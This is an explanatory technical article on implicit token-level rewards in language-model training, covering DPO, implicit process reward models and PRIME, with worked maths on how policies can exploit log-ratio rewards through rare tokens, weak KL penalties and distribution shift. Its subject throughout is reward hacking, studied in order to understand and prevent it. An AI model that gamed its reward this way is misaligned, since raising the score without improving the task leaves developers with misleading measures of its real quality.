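# How language models exploit implicit token-level rewards, and whether updating the reward model online prevents it

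## What is an implicit token-level reward?

An implicit token-level reward is a score for a single token (a word or piece of a word) in a text that a language model has written. The score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that a trained language model gives the token to the probability that a reference language model gives it. The reward is called "implicit" because nobody has to label individual tokens as good or bad, and neither model has a separate output for scores.

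Researchers use these scores as rewards to train another language model by reinforcement learning. The known danger is that this model learns to get higher scores without getting better at the task. PRIME (Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards), a 2025 training method, addresses this by retraining the reward model throughout the run.

### Probabilities, policies and policy gradients

A language model takes the text so far and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A program generates text by drawing one token from those probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities, and its logarithm is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities.

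Pretraining adjusts the model's weights to give ordinary text high probability. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) note that this objective reinforces every token equally, whatever its quality. Reinforcement learning instead weights tokens by how good the outcome was. The language model being trained is called the policy, and an answer sampled from it during training is called a rollout. Each rollout is scored by a separate component, which can be an outcome verifier (a rule that checks the final answer against a known result or runs a program's tests) or a reward model (a neural network).

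The policy gradient is the usual way to turn ratings into weight changes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reduces it to a product of two quantities: the direction to move the weights to make the chosen token more likely at its position, and a number for how good the choice was. A positive number makes the token more likely next time, and a negative number makes it less likely.

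A natural candidate for the number is the return, the sum of all rewards from that token to the end of the answer. Returns are noisy, so practitioners subtract a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected return. The difference is called the advantage. The baseline does not depend on which token the policy drew, so subtracting it reduces the noise without changing the average direction of the update. A common baseline is the mean reward of the other answers to the same prompt. Suppose the policy writes four answers to a maths problem and one is right, with reward 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The right answer has an advantage of 1, since the other three average 0. Each wrong answer has an advantage of −1/3, since the other three average 1/3.

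Every token of the right answer gets that same reward of 1, including the tokens of a mistake that the policy later corrected. A process reward model (PRM) is meant to fix this by scoring the parts of an answer as well as the whole, but it normally needs labels for the parts. One automatic way to get them is to stop after each step, sample several continuations and count how many reach the right result. With ten steps and eight continuations per step, one problem requires 80 extra continuations. Implicit rewards are attractive because they could score the parts without this extra sampling.

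### How a trained model becomes a reward

The formula comes from work on human preferences. The standard recipe had two stages. Developers trained an explicit reward model, a language model with an added output layer that returns a score directly, on pairs of answers that people had compared. They then used reinforcement learning to maximize that score minus a penalty. The penalty was a constant β times the KL divergence between the policy and a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model they had started from. (KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and is zero when they are equal.)

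Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from a known result: this penalized objective has an exact best solution. For a prompt x and an answer y, the best policy π\* is

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y) / β ) / Z(x)

The best policy starts from the reference model's probabilities and scales each one up or down according to reward. Z(x) is whatever number makes the results add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

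r(x,y) = β log( π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) assumes, as the older recipe did, that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both answers reply to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is the implicit reward:

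r(y) = β log( π_φ(y) / π_ref(y) )

Here π_φ is the model that DPO trains, and the prompt is left out to save space. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, any reward function consistent with that account of preferences has an equivalent of this form that differs from it only by an amount that depends on the prompt.

In DPO, π_φ is the final model that people use. It can also score text that another model writes. Reinforcement learning on implicit rewards uses it this way, with the policy writing the text, π_φ providing the numerator of the reward's probability ratio, and π_ref providing the denominator.

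### One score per token

Since the logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum over its tokens, the implicit reward is one too:

r(y) = Σ β log( π_φ(y_t | y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | y_<t) )

where y_t is the token at position t and y_<t stands for everything before it. The split is exact and holds for any two language models that write from left to right. An explicit reward model that returns one number at the end offers nothing comparable.

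A token's score is positive when π_φ gives it more probability than the reference does, negative when π_φ gives it less, and zero when the two probabilities are equal, however high or low they are. By itself, the score measures how the two models differ, so treating it as a measure of quality requires a further argument.

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) supplied one. It treats writing as a sequence of decisions, where the text so far is the situation and the next token is the move. The value of a situation is the total reward expected from there on, and a Q-function gives the total expected from making a particular move there. If π_φ is the best policy for some reward under the KL penalty, β times each token's log ratio equals the reward at that token plus the resulting change in value, which is an advantage in the sense above.

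When reward arrives only at the end of an answer, adding up the scores of the first t tokens cancels the intermediate values and leaves the value after token t minus the value at the prompt. The sum therefore shows how much the answer's prospects have improved or worsened since the prompt. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the current form of this interpretation, in which the partial sum is the Q value of the latest token.

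The derivation above assumes an optimal π_φ. The 2024 paper offers some evidence that real models come close. Rafailov and colleagues used DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on summaries of Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary of a post about a salary negotiation and planted two errors in it, changing the offer from $38,000 to $250,000 and the entry-level job to a management job. The scores of the erroneous tokens stood out, while those of the other tokens changed little. This is encouraging, but the model was fixed and scored a prepared text, and Rafailov and colleagues present the result as an early qualitative sign.

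### The implicit process reward model

DPO needs pairs of answers. In mathematics and programming it is often easier to get a plain verdict on each answer, right or wrong. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*, kept the log ratio and trained it on such verdicts. The total r(y) goes through the sigmoid function, σ(r) = 1 / (1 + e^−r), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the result serves as the predicted chance that the answer is correct. With a label l of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the training loss is the cross-entropy

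L = −[ l · log σ(r(y)) + (1 − l) · log( 1 − σ(r(y)) ) ]

which is large when the prediction is confident and wrong. (The formula in the 2024 paper lacks the leading minus sign.) For training data Yuan and colleagues took about 33,000 maths problems, had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, write eight answers to each, and checked the answers against the known results. They set β to 0.05 by experiment. The product is an implicit PRM: a log-ratio model that saw only verdicts on final answers, which one then reads token by token or step by step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the name more widely, for any method that infers step scores without step labels.

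The main proposition of the 2024 paper concerns the partial sum q_t, the total of the first t token scores:

q_t = β log E[ exp( r(y) / β ) ]

The expectation E is over the endings that the reference model would write after those t tokens. The partial sum is therefore a kind of average of the final reward over possible endings, which is why Yuan and colleagues call it a Q value. The only assumption they state is that the reward is the log ratio of two language models.

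In the proof, exp(r/β) is the ratio of π_φ's probability for the full answer to the reference model's. Averaging over the reference model's endings weights each ending by its reference probability, which cancels the same probability in the denominator. The remaining terms are π_φ's probabilities for all possible endings, which add up to one, so the average equals the ratio for the tokens already written. The partial sum is β times the logarithm of that ratio.

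That argument doesn't use correctness labels, so the identity would hold even for two models picked at random. It guarantees that partial scores agree with the reward model's own final score, but not that the final score is related to correctness. That relationship has to come from training, which constrains only the total, so many ways of dividing the same total among the tokens fit the labels equally well.

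The average also gives more weight to high-reward endings than a plain mean of the final reward would. It lies between that mean and the maximum reward, approaching the maximum as β shrinks. It covers endings that the reference model would write, but a policy partway through training may write rather different ones.

The implicit PRM worked for choosing among finished answers. Yuan and colleagues had three models write 4, 16 or 64 answers to each problem in a standard set of competition maths and kept the answer that the reward model ranked highest. The cross-entropy version averaged 48.4% accuracy. Their own implementation of Math-Shepherd, which labels steps by sampling continuations, averaged 47.8% and needed about 38.8 times as much computation for data and training. The 0.6-point gap is slight, and the case for the method is mostly that it needs less computation. The reward model was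 static and no policy trained against it, so these results don't show what would happen during such training.

### Four tokens, worked through

Suppose β = 0.05 and an answer has four tokens, to which π_φ assigns 2, 1, 0.5 and 4 times the probability that the reference model does.

| Token | Probability ratio | Token score (0.05 × log ratio) | Running total | Return from here on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
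| 1 | 2 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.069 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 3 | 0.5 | −0.035 | 0 | 0.035 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.069 | 0.069 | 0.069 |

The total is 0.069, which the sigmoid turns into a predicted chance of correctness of about 0.517. Before any training, π_φ is a copy of the reference model, so every ratio is 1 and the prediction is exactly 0.5 for every answer. A prediction of 0.9 requires a total of about 2.2, which takes a combined ratio of roughly 10^19. Over an answer of 500 tokens, an implicit PRM can reach that ratio through many small preferences, with π_φ giving each token on average about 9% more probability than the reference model does.

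Token 3 has a negative score but a positive return, because a high-scoring token follows it. A policy gradient with no baseline makes token 3 more likely if it uses returns, and less likely if it uses each token's score alone. So what a policy learns from a set of scores depends partly on how the training algorithm adds them up.

### Reward exploitation and distribution shift

Any learned reward stands in for something else, such as correct proofs or summaries that people find useful. Reward exploitation, also called reward hacking or gaming, means raising the measured reward while what it was meant to measure stays the same or gets worse.

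Distribution shift is a difference between the text a reward model was trained on and the text it scores. Reinforcement learning normally causes it, because training changes what the policy writes. In the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues justify the KL penalty partly by saying that it keeps the policy near text on which the reward model is accurate. Gao and colleagues argue that as the policy drifts, the reward model must be updated often to limit both distribution shift and reward hacking.

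Distribution shift and exploitation overlap, but either can occur alone. A reward model can score unfamiliar text wrongly in ways that don't benefit the policy, which is shift without exploitation. It can also score familiar text wrongly, for example by rewarding a phrase that happened to be common in correct answers, and a policy can exploit that error while still producing familiar text.

Yuan and colleagues' results suggest how far implicit reward can diverge from correctness. The π_φ trained with cross-entropy solved 28.6% of competition problems, against 45.2% for the reference model it started from. Yet text sampled from π_φ has a positive implicit reward on average, and text sampled from the reference model a negative one, because both averages are KL divergences up to sign and the factor β. The reward model therefore scores its own text higher, on average, than text from a model that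 is better at math. This comparison involved no reinforcement learning, but a policy that moved toward π_φ would also gain implicit reward, even if it solved fewer problems.

Detecting exploitation in a training run requires a second measure that the policy is not maximizing. For maths and code, this can be accuracy on problems kept out of training, as checked by an outcome verifier. For other tasks, it is quality as judged by people or a separate model. Reward that keeps rising while accuracy or judged quality stays flat or falls is a sign of exploitation. Wang and colleagues describe a study at the AI company Anthropic in which researchers split their preference data in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, then trained policies to maximize one of the two scores while recording both. The scores agreed early on but diverged at high reward, where the score used for training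 gave too much credit.

Such curves are easy to misread. Accuracy can go flat because the policy already solves every problem it can. If the reward model is retrained during the run, different scorers produce the rewards at step 100 and step 1,000, so a rising line is weaker evidence than it appears. The curves also don't show which tokens the policy used to raise its score. Finding those tokens requires reading the rollouts alongside the token scores.

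## What would a policy do if it maximized the log ratio alone?

Without other constraints, a policy that maximized the log ratio would learn to produce, for each prompt, the answer with the highest ratio of probability under π_φ to probability under the reference model. That answer might still be very unlikely under π_φ. This follows from the reward formula, so it holds for any two models, whether or not π_φ has learned to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

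### Two distances in one reward

Let π be the policy. It does not appear in the log ratio, but adding and subtracting log π(y) brings it in:

log( π_φ(y) / π_ref(y) ) = log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) − log( π(y) / π_φ(y) )

Averaging over the answers that π writes turns each term on the right into a KL divergence:

E_π[ log( π_φ(y) / π_ref(y) ) ] = KL(π, π_ref) − KL(π, π_φ)

*Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives this identity for whole answers, and *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) derives it for a single token. Both papers are about on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities on text the student wrote. Their teacher corresponds to π_φ here.

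A policy can raise its reward by moving closer to π_φ or by moving away from the reference model. A policy identical to π_φ earns KL(π_φ, π_ref), which is positive, but it can earn more by moving away from both models, as long as its distance from the reference grows faster than its distance from π_φ.

### The effect of a KL penalty

The usual safeguard is to subtract α times KL(π, π_ref) from the reward. Here α sets the strength of the penalty, while β scales the reward itself. Substituting the identity gives

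β E_π[ log( π_φ / π_ref ) ] − α KL(π, π_ref) = (β − α) KL(π, π_ref) − β KL(π, π_φ)

When α equals β, the first term vanishes and the optimal policy is π_φ. When α is larger than β, the optimum lies between the reference and π_φ. When α is smaller than β, the policy still gains by moving away from the reference, so the optimum lies beyond π_φ.

For a single choice of token a, the optimum is

π\*(a) ∝ π_ref(a)^(1 − β/α) · π_φ(a)^(β/α)

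where ∝ means that one rescales the results to add up to one. This is the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, from the previous section, with the log ratio as the reward and α as the penalty. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows why no other policy does as well. The whole objective can be rewritten as a constant minus α times KL(π, π\*), and that divergence is zero only when π equals π\*. Yang and colleagues call the case of β/α above one "reward extrapolation".

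Suppose three tokens are possible at some position. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.299 and 0.001, and π_φ gives them 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. Their log ratios are about −0.15, 0.27 and 2.30.

| KL penalty α | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2β | 65.3% | 34.4% | 0.3% |
| β (same as π_φ) | 60.0% | 39.0% | 1.0% |
| β/2 | 45.8% | 45.3% | 8.9% |
| β/3 | 20.9% | 31.5% | 47.5% |
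| β/5 | 0.3% | 1.1% | 98.6% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

π_φ is ten times as likely as the reference model to write token C, but still does so only 1% of the time. A policy that copied π_φ would get an average log ratio of 0.034 at this position, while one that always wrote C would get 2.30, about 67 times as much. With no penalty, as in PRIME, maximizing the log ratio alone would put all the probability on C.

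The same formula holds for whole answers, with y in place of a. When α is below β, the best policy for whole answers differs from the one obtained by applying the formula separately at each position. The whole-answer policy also favors tokens that lead to text on which π_φ and the reference disagree strongly, because such text offers more reward later. At α = β, this extra preference disappears and the two policies are the same.

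The penalty can also refer to a different model from the one in the ratio's denominator. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) takes the ratio from a small model before and after reinforcement learning, and penalizes a larger student for leaving its own starting point. The optimum is then the student's starting probabilities multiplied by a power of the ratio. In general, no value of α makes this equal to π_φ, so setting α equal to β no longer makes the student stop at π_φ.

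### Why the largest ratios fall on rare tokens

No probability exceeds one, so a token's ratio cannot exceed one divided by its reference probability. The maximum is 1/0.70 for token A, a log ratio of 0.36, and 1,000 for token C, a log ratio of 6.9. Only tokens with low reference probability can therefore score very high, though many of them have ratios below one. The ratio also averages exactly one over tokens sampled from the reference model, so tokens with a ratio of 10 or more can together hold at most 10% of the reference probability.

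The log ratio also doesn't measure how much probability the models give a token. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling*, prove this with two models that differ only in how they divide a share of probability, ε, among the policy's candidate tokens. Suppose one model splits that share 80/20 between two tokens and the other splits it 20/80. The tokens' log ratios are 1.39 and −1.39 whether ε is 90% or a millionth. As ε shrinks, the two models become almost indistinguishable, but the reward and the update to the policy stay the same.

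Zhao and colleagues also give an example from two real models, scored on text from a policy that had not yet been trained. At one position, reinforcement learning had cut the probability of the token "5" from 0.12 to 0.00002. The reward at that position was negative and the largest in absolute size of the 8,192 in the answer, although only 12% of the probability there had moved.

A high log ratio can still identify the best token. If π_φ were exactly the best policy for some true reward under a KL penalty, ranking tokens by log ratio would be the same as ranking them by Q value, and token C would be the best choice. *D²-OPD* (Fang, Wang and Pei, 2026) gives this as the reason for going beyond the teacher. On this view, π_φ writes C so rarely only because the penalty kept it close to the reference, and a policy with a weaker penalty would do better.

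The ratio is least reliable where it can be largest. An implicit PRM learns from sampled answers, in which a token with a reference probability of 0.001 appears about once in a thousand visits to the same position. Fang and colleagues prove that a policy can exploit errors in the score even when the average error is small. Suppose π_φ gives a group of tokens a total probability of one in a million. Every token's correct score is zero, but the measured score of this group is too high by 13.8. The mean squared error, weighted by π_φ's probabilities, is only about 0.0002, yet at α = β/2 the optimum puts half of all probability on the group. For any fixed amount of overshoot, an error with an average size arbitrarily close to zero can make the optimum put any share of probability below 100% on such a group.

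Fang and colleagues address this by setting a hard limit on the KL divergence from π_φ at each position, instead of using a fixed multiplier. With their usual limit of 1, the same group of tokens could get at most about 12% of the probability. This guarantee is also a mathematical result, and it is weaker for more common tokens.

Some evidence from trained policies suggests that moderate overshoot improves accuracy and larger overshoot reduces it. Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to turn Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, into a mathematics teacher, then trained the original model on the log ratio between the two. With β/α below one, accuracy and answer length fell between those of the starting model and the teacher, as the formula predicts. At 1.25, the student averaged 48.0% on four competition benchmarks, against 46.0% for the teacher. At 1.5, training could become unstable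 and accuracy fell. Fang and colleagues used the method with a different teacher and student and measured average accuracies of 26.1%, 32.1% and 23.3% at β/α values of 1, 1.25 and 2, with one training run each.

Yang and colleagues attribute the decline to exploitation, in which the student fits the peaks of the log ratio, including tokens whose scores are too high because of bias. This explanation is consistent with the derivation, but it remains a hypothesis because they report accuracy and length, not which tokens became more common.

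### What holds a real policy back

A policy learns only from tokens it writes. In the example above, a policy that starts as a copy of the reference has less than a 1% chance of writing token C at that position in any of eight rollouts. Even an exact gradient, averaged over all possible tokens, would initially favor B over C by a factor of about 37. The gradient for each token's logit (its raw score inside the network) is the token's probability times its advantage, which is 0.087 for B and 0.0023 for C. C's larger reward has little effect until the policy starts writing C.

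*Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence* (2026) describes the same asymmetry for a ratio with the policy in the denominator. The policy seldom samples the text that earns large positive rewards and often samples the text that earns large negative ones. With a fixed reference model, this asymmetry holds at the start of training, when the policy and the reference are the same. The protection then weakens, because the policy can learn to write C often while C's score stays at 2.30.

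Clipping slows the process further. Common algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) use it to remove the incentive to raise a token's probability once it has risen by a set fraction, often 20%, since the current batch of rollouts was sampled. At 20% a batch, token C needs about 34 batches to climb from 0.1% to 50%, and each batch has to contain it. Some implementations also restrict the reward to the tokens that are currently most likely under the policy. Feng and colleagues do this, so a very rare token gets no direct reward until it becomes one of the most likely.

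Adding an outcome reward changes the optimum, whereas rare sampling and clipping mostly slow the policy's approach to it. With β = 0.05, writing C instead of B adds about 0.10 to the implicit reward. If a correct answer receives a reward of 1 and the two rewards are added, the swap raises the expected total reward unless it lowers the chance of a correct answer by more than about 10 percentage points. Ten such swaps in one answer add as much reward as getting the answer right. The outcome reward also does not discourage tokens that leave correctness unchanged, such as a stock phrase inserted into a sound proof.

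### Scoring each token or the whole answer

Developers can give the policy its log-ratio reward as one number per answer or as a score per token. On average, the policy learns the same thing from either, provided that the rollouts come from the current policy and each token gets its full return.

To see why, write r_1, r_2 and so on for the token scores in an answer of T tokens. With token-level rewards, the number attached to token t is its return, r_t + … + r_T. With a whole-answer reward, it is r_1 + … + r_T. The difference is the reward collected before token t, which was already settled when the policy drew that token. It therefore acts as a baseline. A baseline has no effect on the average update because the probabilities at a position always add up to one:

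Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) = ∇ Σ π(a) = ∇1 = 0

where ∇ is the direction in which to change the weights and the sum runs over every possible token. In the previous section's four-token answer, the third token had a return of 0.035, while the whole answer's reward was 0.069. The difference of 0.035 (after rounding) is what the first two tokens had earned. Splitting the reward changes how noisy the updates are, but not the policy's average incentive.

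Rafailov and colleagues reach a related conclusion in *From r to Q* using potential-based shaping, which adds Φ(text after the token) − Φ(text before the token) to each token's reward, where Φ can be any function of the text so far. Over a whole answer, all the Φ values cancel except the first and last, so shaping changes when the reward arrives but not which answer to a prompt earns most. The paper cites a 1999 proof by Andrew Ng and others that such shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. An optimal π_φ's token scores include the change in value at each token, which is a shaping term with the value of the text so far as Φ.

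Token scores therefore don't, by themselves, give a policy a new way to exploit the reward. The policy's average incentive to write an answer is the same however the answer's total is divided among its tokens. This holds even when the total is too high, and if the totals are right, an odd division does no harm on average.

Three common practices break this equivalence. The first is discounting, which shrinks rewards that arrive later. Yang and colleagues derive the exact gradient with full sums but note that current distillation work uses a discount factor of zero, so each token gets credit only for its own score. Feng and colleagues also use a discount factor of zero. How the reward is divided among tokens then matters a great deal, as it did for the third token of the four-token answer, and correctness labels constrain that division only loosely. The table for tokens A, B and C then applies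 separately at every position.

Clipping breaks the equivalence because it depends on the sign of the number assigned to each token. A token can have a negative return in an answer with a positive total. Clipping then limits how far the token's probability can fall if the algorithm uses the return, but how far it can rise if the algorithm uses the total. Normalizing rewards token by token can also break the equivalence. For instance, subtracting the average score from every token before adding up the returns makes each return depend on how many tokens remain, which affects answer length.

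### When the policy is its own reference

Suppose the denominator is the current policy instead of a frozen model. The term KL(π, π_ref) is then a policy's distance from itself, which is zero, and the average reward becomes

E_π[ log( π_φ(y) / π(y) ) ] = −KL(π, π_φ)

The objective's highest possible value is zero, which the policy reaches only by matching π_φ. Fang and colleagues give this objective as the standard one for on-policy distillation. Apart from the factor β, it is the same as the objective with a fixed reference model and α = β, which is why Yang and colleagues treat distillation as a special case of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

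If the policy starts as a copy of the earlier reference, token C's first score is again 2.30. The score falls to zero when the policy writes C 1% of the time, as π_φ does, to about −2.2 at 8.9%, and to −4.6 when the policy always writes C. With a frozen reference model, the score would stay at 2.30 throughout.

This only works if the denominator stays close to the current policy. If developers copy the policy into the reference every hundred steps, scores stay fixed between copies, and the policy can overshoot until the next one.

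Matching π_φ also doesn't guarantee a good policy. Yuan and colleagues' cross-entropy model was worse at competition problems than its reference model. A policy that started as that reference model and maximized this reward perfectly would therefore get worse at them too.

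## Why does a log-ratio reward attach to particular words?

A log-ratio reward attaches to particular words because training can change the reward only by changing the probabilities of particular tokens. To raise the reward of "the answer is yes", training has to make those tokens more likely, which can make "the answer is sure" less likely and so lower its reward. An explicit reward model avoids this trade-off because it computes its score from an internal representation of the finished answer.

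Nearly all the evidence comes from static reward models, which researchers trained once and then tested on prepared answers. These tests show what a policy could exploit, but they don't show whether any policy did.

### The accuracy gap

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) reported early on, in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, that implicit reward models do worse on unfamiliar text. They trained explicit reward models and DPO models on the same human or GPT-4 preferences, then measured accuracy, which is how often a model gives the preferred answer the higher reward. Each training run started from one of three language models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and used one of three datasets. They tested the resulting models on held-out pairs from the training dataset and on pairs from five other datasets.

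Implicit and explicit models were about equally accurate on the held-out pairs, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of comparisons. On the unfamiliar datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90%. The average gap was about 3 percentage points and the largest was 7. In one typical case, both models scored 70.8% on held-out pairs, but on the unfamiliar datasets the implicit model fell to 59.7% and the explicit one to 64.1%. The exceptions included a small implicit model trained on chatbot conversations, which was about one point more accurate than its explicit counterpart on two of the five unfamiliar datasets.

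Lin and colleagues also tested the implicit model on prompts from the usual source with answers written by a different language model. It did worse there too. Reinforcement learning causes this kind of shift.

### One training step, two kinds of reward

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause by working out how one training step changes the reward of an answer outside the training data.

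A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden representation. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. The model's last layer has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary, and multiplying a row by the representation gives that token's logit. An explicit reward model has a single row instead, and multiplying it by the representation of the finished answer gives the reward.

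Take a training pair with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, and let ȳ be some other answer. Both kinds of model minimize the DPO loss, −ln σ( r(y⁺) − r(y⁻) ). Razin and colleagues assume that training changes only the last layer, so the representations h stay fixed. For an explicit model, one step then gives

change in r(ȳ) = η g · ⟨ h(ȳ), h(y⁺) − h(y⁻) ⟩

η is the learning rate, and g is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two representations point in the same direction. The reward of ȳ therefore rises if its representation is more aligned with that of the preferred answer, y⁺, than with that of the rejected one. The words affect this change only through the representation, so the reward of a paraphrase can rise even if it shares no words with y⁺.

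For an implicit model, the change is a sum over every pairing of a token in ȳ (position k) with a token in the training answer (position l):

change in r(ȳ) ≈ η g β² · [ Σ ρ_kl(y⁺) ⟨ h(ȳ_<k), h(y⁺_<l) ⟩ − Σ ρ_kl(y⁻) ⟨ h(ȳ_<k), h(y⁻_<l) ⟩ ]

The inner products now compare the text that comes before the two tokens. The coefficient ρ (rho) depends on the tokens themselves. To compute it for a pair of tokens:

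- start from 1 if they are the same token and 0 if they are different;
- subtract the probability of ȳ's token in the training answer's context;
- subtract the probability of the training answer's token in ȳ's context;
- add the probability that two tokens, one drawn from each context, would match.

When the tokens are the same, ρ is positive, and the implicit model behaves much like the explicit one in that ȳ gains reward if its context resembles that of the preferred answer. When the tokens differ, ρ can be negative, and it tends to be when each token would have been a likely choice in the other's place, as is often the case with synonyms.

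For example, suppose that both contexts give "yes" a probability of 50%, "sure" 40% and some third word 10%. Two words, one drawn from each context, match with probability 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.42. If both answers use "yes", ρ is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.42 = 0.42. If the preferred answer uses "yes" and ȳ uses "sure", ρ is 0 − 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.42 = −0.48. Training on "yes" therefore lowers the reward of "sure" in similar contexts, although both words express agreement. The probabilities at one position add up to one, so raising the probability of "yes" takes probability from other words, and the shared last layer extends this trade-off to similar positions in other answers. The signs are reversed for the rejected answer, so making "no" less likely can raise the reward of "never".

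A similar formula holds for an implicit PRM, which learns from correctness labels. Under the same assumption, a step on one labelled answer y changes r(ȳ) by η β² (l − σ(r(y))) times the first of the two sums, with y in place of y⁺. The coefficient ρ is the same, so the change still depends on the exact tokens.

If training also changes the representations, the formula gains extra terms that depend on the network's architecture and are hard to interpret. The derivation therefore doesn't establish how a reward model behaves when all its weights are trained, as they were in Razin and colleagues' experiments.

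### Words the reward model never saw

Razin and colleagues proved that, in the simplest case, the implicit model learns nothing about new words. Their Theorem 2 assumes that the representations are fixed, every training answer is a single token, both kinds of model can rank the whole training set correctly, and the learning rate is small enough. Under these conditions, both kinds come to fit the training set perfectly. But on pairs of tokens that never appeared as training answers, the implicit model's accuracy stays at exactly 0.5 throughout training, whatever the representations are.

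The proof follows from the last layer, where each token has its own row of weights. When two answers to the same prompt, y⁺ and y⁻, are one token each, the difference in their rewards depends only on the rows for those two tokens, because the normalizing constant in their probabilities cancels. Training therefore never changes the row of a token missing from the training answers. Two such tokens start with equal rewards and stay tied, and a tie counts as half a correct ranking.

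An explicit model can do better. After enough training, it correctly ranks every new pair that the maximum-margin direction ranks correctly. This is the direction in representation space that separates preferred from rejected training answers by the widest gap. But if the representations of new good answers don't lie on the same side as those of old ones, the explicit model fails too.

The theorem concerns new answers rather than new prompts. Razin and colleagues cite a proof by Shawn Im and Yixuan Li that, under similar conditions, implicit models can generalize well to new prompts when the answers are the ones used in training. A reward tied to words would behave the same way.

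The exact tie doesn't hold with correctness labels. When answers are labelled one at a time, the normalizing constant no longer cancels, so the rows of unseen tokens also move, by amounts that depend on how probable each token already was. Longer answers also break the tie, and negative values of ρ can then push accuracy on paraphrases below 0.5.

### Agreeing in other words

Razin and colleagues produced such a result in a small experiment. They took statements from a dataset about personality, 80 for training and 40 for testing, and trained reward models to prefer agreement to disagreement. They wrote four agreeing answers, such as "A truthful reply is yes" and "In my view, the answer is sure", and four disagreeing ones, such as "Considering the statement, I say no" and "My judgement: never". They added paraphrases for the test, with "My response would be certainly" and "My response would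 be absolutely" for agreement, and "I lean toward not really" and "I lean toward nope" for disagreement.

| Answers | Statements | Explicit accuracy | Implicit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Training | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Original wording | New | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Paraphrased | Training | 1.0 | 0.022 |
| Paraphrased | New | 1.0 | 0.019 |

These are averages over four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, with three training runs each. Other learning rates and values of β from 0.005 to 0.1 gave similar results. The implicit models handled new statements well, but with new wording they gave disagreement the higher reward about 98% of the time. The starting models' representations already contained the information needed to handle new wording. For the chat-tuned models, the maximum-margin direction computed from the original answers ranked every paraphrased pair correctly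 before any reward training.

Failing to recognize a paraphrase would give a score around 0.5, and the choice of wording may partly explain why the score is near zero instead. Two of the four original disagreeing answers begin with "My", while none of the agreeing ones do, so training would tend to make "My" less likely as a first word. Both new agreeing answers begin with "My", which would lower their reward. This would still be a token-level cue, but other paraphrases might have given a score closer to 0.5.

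### Paraphrase, translation and a change of subject

Razin and colleagues then ran tests on more realistic data, using six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one set of reward models on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of general chat answers, and another on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a collection of maths solutions. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the answers in the UltraFeedback test set and translated them into French and Spanish. Razin and colleagues read 40 of the paraphrases and judged 39 faithful. Two further tests, on maths and code, came from RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. Each test had about 200 pairs.

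The accuracies, in percent, are averages over the six models and three runs of each.

| Test set | Explicit, trained on chat | Implicit, trained on chat | Explicit, trained on maths | Implicit, trained on maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
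| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardBench maths | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

Among the chat-trained models, the explicit reward model was more accurate than the implicit one in all 18 comparisons on the original UltraFeedback answers, all 18 on the paraphrases, and most on the translations. All the models had fitted their training pairs almost perfectly, so the gap comes from how well they generalize.

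The chat results support the explanation less directly than the agreement experiment does. The gap between the implicit and explicit models was 10.6 points before paraphrasing and 10.8 after, so changing the words lowered both models' scores by about the same amount. Translation, which changes nearly every word, lowered the implicit model's score by about 3 points and the explicit model's by 9 to 11. Razin and colleagues reply that the wording already shifts in the ordinary test set, since its answers resemble the training answers in meaning but use other words. That is plausible and would explain why the gap appears before paraphrasing, but not why translation narrowed it.

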